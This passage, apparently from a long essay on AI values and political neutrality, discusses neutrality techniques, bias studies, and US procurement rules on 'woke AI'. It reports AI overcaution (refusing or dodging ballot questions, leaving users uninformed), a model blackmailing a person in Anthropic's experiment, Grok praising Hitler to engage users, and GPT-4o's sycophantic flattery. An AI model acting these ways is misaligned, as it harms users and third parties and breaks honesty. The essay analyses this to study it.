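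Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would fix ten known faults, including deception, for which good tests already existed. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But a developer that wants its model to be caring, or to respect human agency, has no comparable test.

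Some insiders also think the existing methods have worked well overall. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger judged most current models "pretty well aligned," although he was very worried about future ones. Users who ask a chatbot for ordinary advice would probably agree about current models, since they mostly see the kind of conversation that developers have trained for most heavily. The failures that worry Lindsey are more likely to appear when a model works for hours without anyone watching.

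A developer therefore chooses between values it has selected but can only partly instill and values it hasn't selected at all. Imperfect training doesn't justify the second option. A company that has written "do not blackmail anyone" can at least recognize the blackmail of Kyle as a failure and look for the cause, as Anthropic did. A company without stated values would still be appalled by the blackmail, but it would find it harder to judge subtler results, such as Qwen's preference for China.

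### Grok and the instruction to be blunt

Grok's behavior in July 2025 shows how much can depend on a few sentences added after training. After Grok praised Hitler in replies to posts on the social network X, xAI apologized and blamed an update to the software around Grok rather than the underlying model. It said the update had been active for 16 hours.

xAI blamed a handful of instructions. One told Grok to say things as they are and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, to reply the way a human would, and to keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to engage users, and to reinforce whatever hateful views already appeared in a thread.

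On xAI's account, Grok was instructed to be candid and also to match the people it was talking to, some of whom were posting hate speech. People usually focus on the first instruction, but a blunt model that ignored its surroundings might have been rude to everyone. Neither instruction mentions Hitler or Jews, and an employee reading them one at a time could easily have approved both. The trouble came from how the model combined them and from the posts it was responding to.

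This explanation comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming outdated instructions rather than the model it was selling. The instructions can't be the whole cause, because a model can be steered toward praising Hitler only if it has learned from its training text how people who praise Hitler write. Most large models have learned this. The same instructions might have done less harm in a model whose training had given it a firmer character.

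The episode differs from Anthropic's experiments because the problem lay in standing instructions, which are easy to change. xAI could remove the lines within hours, whereas a developer that finds an unwanted value in the model itself has to retrain it and then check that the new training has carried over. xAI said it identified the lines responsible by removing instructions and watching what changed, which it could also have done before the update went live.

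## What happens to users when a model tries to be neutral

Suppose Leah's mother asks a chatbot whether to vote for a state measure that would create school vouchers, which give parents public money for private schooling. A voucher would help her send Leah to a Jewish school. Opponents say the measure would drain money from the public school Ruth attends. The chatbot is now in the teacher's position, and its developer wants it to be neutral.

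### Whether a neutral answer is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no answer would be completely neutral, in the sense of not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They write that any ideal of neutrality already affirms values such as tolerance and civility, that the middle of the political spectrum is a position like any other, and that silence favors whichever side is stronger. Nobody could verify that a model was neutral either, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hard to know. The people who select training text and rate answers also have biases, and because a model's wording is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

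These arguments prove less than the title suggests. A chatbot that recommended vouchers worth half as much would be taking a position on vouchers, but one that explained each side's case and recommended nothing would not. Silence may help the stronger side, but Rawls had already given up on neutral effects. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that neutrality in justifying political principles may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance, a view close to Patten's.

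Their practical advice doesn't depend on neutrality being strictly impossible. They quote Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and describe eight techniques for getting closer to it, each with drawbacks.

### Four answers to the voucher question

Four of the techniques apply to a single answer. The table shows invented examples of how a chatbot might use each one with Leah's mother.

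| Technique | The chatbot's answer | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss ballot measures." | She learns nothing, not even which families would qualify. |
| Avoidance | "Vouchers are public money that parents can spend on private schooling." | She knew that already, and may not notice that her question went unanswered. |
| Reasonable pluralism | The best case for vouchers, the best case against them, and where the two sides disagree about the facts | She has to read a long answer and still make up her own mind. |
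| Output transparency | "I'd vote no, because public schools would lose money. My answers on education tend to lean left." | She gets a clear opinion, but the warning may not stop it from influencing her. |

Fisher and colleagues point out that refusing to answer can keep people from learning their rights, even though it looks like the safest option and treats both sides alike if the model refuses everyone. A model that refuses only one side's questions is biased. Avoidance can mislead users more subtly. In their example, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that the current share is 30 percent. The user may take this factual reply as an endorsement of 30 percent.

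Reasonable pluralism, which means presenting all the reasonable viewpoints, gives Leah's mother the most to consider. But the developer still has to decide which views are reasonable, such as whether to include the view that the state shouldn't run schools at all. An answer that includes every view is unreadable, and one that gives weak and strong views equal space misleads her about the evidence. Teachers face the same problem when they decide which questions are open, and a written specification can settle it only for the questions its writers thought of.

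Output transparency means labeling a biased answer as biased and trusting her to discount it. But Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models influenced people's political decisions even when people knew about the bias. Pluralism seems the best of the four for a question like hers, which depends on how much she values religious schooling and how much she owes other people's children. Output transparency would suit her better if she had asked which of two reading programs works.

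### The same question from different users

The other four techniques concern what a model does across many conversations, or what many models do collectively. With uniform neutrality, a model gives the same answer no matter who asks. Fisher and colleagues write this as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the model, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of facts about the user. Leah's mother would get the same answer as a public school teacher, which is fair, but the model couldn't mention that the nearest Jewish school might not accept vouchers.

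With reflective neutrality, the model mirrors each user's leanings, so it gives Leah's mother arguments for the voucher measure and gives the teacher arguments against it. Fisher and colleagues named it after a practice Carl Rogers made famous, in which a therapist repeats a patient's thought. The developer favors neither side, and both users may feel understood, but neither learns why anyone disagrees.

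System transparency means telling users about a model's general biases. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would break down a model's leanings by topic and describe the text and people that shaped it. Leah's mother could use the label to pick a model that shares her views or one that doesn't.

A user would have a real choice only if models differed. The last technique, neutrality through diversity, therefore relies on many biased models instead of one neutral one, as a city might have left-wing and right-wing newspapers. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, sees an advantage in this because no company would then seem to dictate values to everyone. But in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he asks whether it is good if the AI you choose for its values "only tells you things you already believe." Most users also stay with whatever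 model their phone or employer supplies, so diversity would do little for them.

### How models scored on Fisher's test

Fisher and colleagues tested models from early 2025, all since replaced, on questions about voting, human rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories, and on a set of harmful requests. For each kind of question, they chose the technique they thought appropriate, then checked how often the models used it.

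Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief covering ten models, mostly favors pluralism in answers about political opinions. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave pluralistic answers 99.3 percent of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 percent of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8 percent. GPT-4o also refused every harmful request, while R1 complied with 83 percent of them. The brief reports that open-source models generally showed more political bias and engaged more readily with harmful content than closed models.

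Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious. On statements drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer, it presented several viewpoints 69 percent of the time and avoided the question another 17 percent. Presenting both sides of slavery, which the declaration forbids, would be a serious failure. But the declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, which many reasonable people doubt belongs there. So the total doesn't show whether the model was evading settled questions or recognizing open ones.

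The researchers therefore treat their own judgment as neutral, though they call their choices subjective. They also used GPT-4o to label all the answers, including its own. Two people checked a sample of the labels and agreed with about three-quarters of them. The large differences, such as R1's tendency to help with harmful requests, are probably real, but GPT-4o's near-perfect score deserves less confidence.

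### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray (2025) proposed a definition meant not to depend on the researcher's opinion. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view. Of the answers that both sides approve of equally, the neutral one is the one with the highest approval. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and traces it to Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes in a way that all the major participants can accept.

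In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The questions came from real Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. Five models answered in their usual way, and GPT 5.4 also wrote answers that argued for one side and balanced answers that gave each side a short paragraph. The table shows some of the average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

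| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Finding the neutral answer takes two steps. The first is to discard any answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. This removes Grok's answer, because both sides preferred the balanced one. The remaining four form what economists call a Pareto frontier. The second step is to pick the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between how much each side likes it, which is the balanced one. Without the first step, Grok's answer would have tied with the balanced one, although both sides liked Grok's less, and an answer that everybody hated equally would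 have done just as well.

These are averages, but the definition applies to one question at a time. When Stray and colleagues worked issue by issue, the balanced answer won on 60 percent, and no other answer won on more than 15 percent. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. On vouchers, the best answers reached 0.70 with both, so Leah's mother and the public school teacher might well approve of the same reply even if they vote differently.

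On average, readers rated the balanced answer less than 10 percent below one that argued their own side, a surprisingly small drop. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent among conservatives on abortion. One participant who read the balanced answer on vouchers objected that the other side was simply wrong: "There are not two sides of this coin." Models also received lower ratings on emotionally or politically charged questions, which are often the ones people most want answered.

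An answer that both sides approve of can still be false. Stray expects a side that values accuracy to reject an answer that leaves out that side's evidence, which would catch many errors, but both sides will approve of a mistake they share. The measure also depends on who counts as a side. A survey of white voters in 1850 could have found an answer about slavery in the western territories that North and South approved of equally, without asking any enslaved people. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he calls choosing them perhaps the most challenging part of the idea. He also thinks researchers could consider only a handful of groups at once.

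His measure therefore works best for questions that are already open. Stray and colleagues limited their study to disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

### Testing whether a model treats both sides alike

Developers have mostly tested models' replies rather than their effects on users. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as requests for essays supporting and opposing vouchers. According to Fortune (2025), the company wants Claude to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis." Another model compares the two replies and rates each separately for refusal and hedging, so a developer can see if, say, only the essay against vouchers is full of caveats.

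AI News reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on even-handedness than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The test counts a model as neutral if it serves both sides equally, much like Patten's neutrality of treatment. This is a sensible test for a model that writes speeches and essays on request. But it needs a request from each side, so it can miss a slant in the reply to Leah's mother, who took neither side. A model could also score well by making equally persuasive cases for both sides when the evidence strongly favors one.

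The score also depends on the model doing the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares a Claude grader with a GPT grader. When both sides got helpful replies but one reply was clearer or better argued, Claude marked the pair as uneven, while the GPT grader apparently gave that difference less weight. Neither approach is obviously wrong, since a teacher grading two debaters would also have to decide how much such differences should count.

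*Clash of Languages* (2026), an outside study from November that used Anthropic's grading rules, found that models' political neutrality also shifts with the language of the prompt. Stray cites research on Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over, in which a model's answer about which country it belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. A model could pass a neutrality test in English and still give speakers of each language the answer their side prefers.

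In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Hall and another colleague asked people, rather than models, to read answers and say whether each one favored Democrats or Republicans. An answer is neutral on this measure if readers see no slant in it. Stray and colleagues object that a refusal may have no slant and still be useless. They also found that people's views on issues such as labor unions and the death penalty don't line up neatly with party, so a question about Democrats and Republicans can miss the real disagreement. Hall would like companies to survey their users regularly but thinks large surveys are still too expensive.

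Both groups of outside researchers found a liberal lean. In the 2026 study, the usual answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama all pleased liberals more than conservatives. The gap was largest for GPT, at 0.12, and half that for Claude. But most models' usual answers on vouchers leaned conservative, so Leah's mother might have gotten a conservative answer from a model that people generally consider liberal. Stray and colleagues criticize the companies' own tests as proprietary and opaque, though this is less true of Anthropic's, which other researchers have since been able to use.

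### When acceptance turns into flattery

A teacher using values clarification accepts what a pupil values without approving of it, while a sycophantic model expresses approval. The pupil may find it hard to tell acceptance from approval. If Neil tells a chatbot that Paul had it coming and it replies, "It sounds like you felt disrespected," Neil may well conclude that it agrees with him.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it more sycophantic. Users soon posted examples of it extravagantly praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. In a post that May, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI said the new version also validated users' doubts and fueled their anger. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this had weakened the reward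 that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests and its trial with users looked good.

Training a model on user ratings can reward flattery, even though it seems neutral because the company leaves the verdict to its users. People rate a reply moments after reading it, when flattery feels good. A man who asks for help with a cruel email to his sister may give the model a thumbs-up for writing it. He can't take the rating back if he regrets the email the next morning, and his sister doesn't get to rate the reply.

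Myra Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels like this one in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Across 11 models, they found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who got advice from a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict than those who got advice from a model that wasn't sycophantic. They also rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

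These experiments measured what people said they would do, so they don't show how many actually apologized. They also compared answers that affirmed the user with ones that didn't, so we don't know how Raths's method would have done. A model using it would only have asked the man what he wanted from his sister and whether he had considered alternatives. Vodhanel found that an hour of nonjudgmental attention made some children agree more with teachers, which is a weak reason to suspect that warmth alone can increase trust.

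The results do suggest that neutrality about a user's values is different from neutrality about a quarrel. A model can let the man decide how much his family matters to him. But it has heard only his account of what his sister did, and if it accepts that account without question, it has sided with him. A better reply would ask how she would tell the story. Stray's measure also implies that an answer about a quarrel is fair only if both people could accept the description. A developer can't survey the sister but can train a model to guess what she would say.

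### The risk from a model with opinions

A developer could respond to sycophancy by giving its model firm opinions, but those opinions influence people too. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people discuss politics with several models. The researchers asked the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" but did not ask them to persuade anyone. Afterward, people of all political orientations were up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

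Two points can decide a close election, though only if a large share of voters have such conversations and the effect lasts until they vote. Stray also warns against treating every change of mind as manipulation, since some people may have heard a good argument. If a developer trained a model to have no effect on anyone's vote, he argues, the training would reward the model for hiding information from people who were about to change their minds, or even lying to them. Leah's mother should be able to change her mind about vouchers after learning what they would cost. But she has a complaint if the model left out the strongest argument on the other side, even if her vote stayed the same.

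A model can do harm by flattering people in some conversations and by arguing with them in others. It should be willing to tell the man who asks about his sister that he may be wrong, but it has less reason to volunteer an opinion when Leah's mother asks about vouchers. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for something like this combination, which is harder to train than a single rule because the model has to recognize which kind of conversation it is in.

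### The federal order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order covering language models that federal agencies buy. As quoted in Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), the order requires models to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

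In Rawls's terms, the ban on intentional slant requires neutrality of aim. The exception for judgments that users can see resembles output transparency. But the order singles out one side's ideas as dogma, so it isn't neutral in procedure. A supporter could answer that contractors need examples and that this was the bias people had found.

Some of the order's examples are strong. The White House describes a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images about people of other races, which would fail almost any test of equal treatment. The White House also limits the order to federal purchasing, arguing that government should hesitate to regulate private models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. That is a good argument, since a state has a stronger duty to be neutral than a company does.

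It is hard to decide what violates the rule. In December 2025 the White House's budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which tells agencies how to apply the order. Vendors would have to measure their models' political bias and disclose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. Hickok (2026) objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny. Self-evaluation is a weakness when two reasonable graders can score the same answers differently, because a vendor can choose the grader that gives its model the better score.

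The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised major objections to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In the final version, released in the fall, the agency removed most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow.

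*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah." She thought it showed how unworkable the original requirement was. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what the government's phrase means, and worries that officials could use it to reject whatever they decide is ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause is much less open to political abuse than the drafts were, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

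The executive order remains in force. On October 20, the day after the GSA's clause took effect, a Pentagon purchasing official sent out templates for adding the unbiased AI principles to military contracts and reminded buyers that they must comply with the White House's directives. A company that sells to both agencies could therefore find terms in its Pentagon contract that the GSA had mostly dropped.

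The United States has tried to require neutrality before. Under the Fairness Doctrine, which began in 1949, licensed broadcasters had to cover controversial political issues and present contrasting views. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* notes that many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid controversy instead. An AI company has a similar incentive if an agency can suspend its model over a phrase that nobody has defined. The easiest way to avoid unsolicited ideology is to train the model to say as little as possible. Someone who asks an agency's chatbot how vouchers work may then get a refusal, which was the least useful answer in the table.

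The government could reduce this risk by publishing its test questions and having people on both sides of each issue rate the answers, as Stray and colleagues did. Officials would still choose the issues and decide which groups count as sides, but vendors and voters could see those choices and dispute them.
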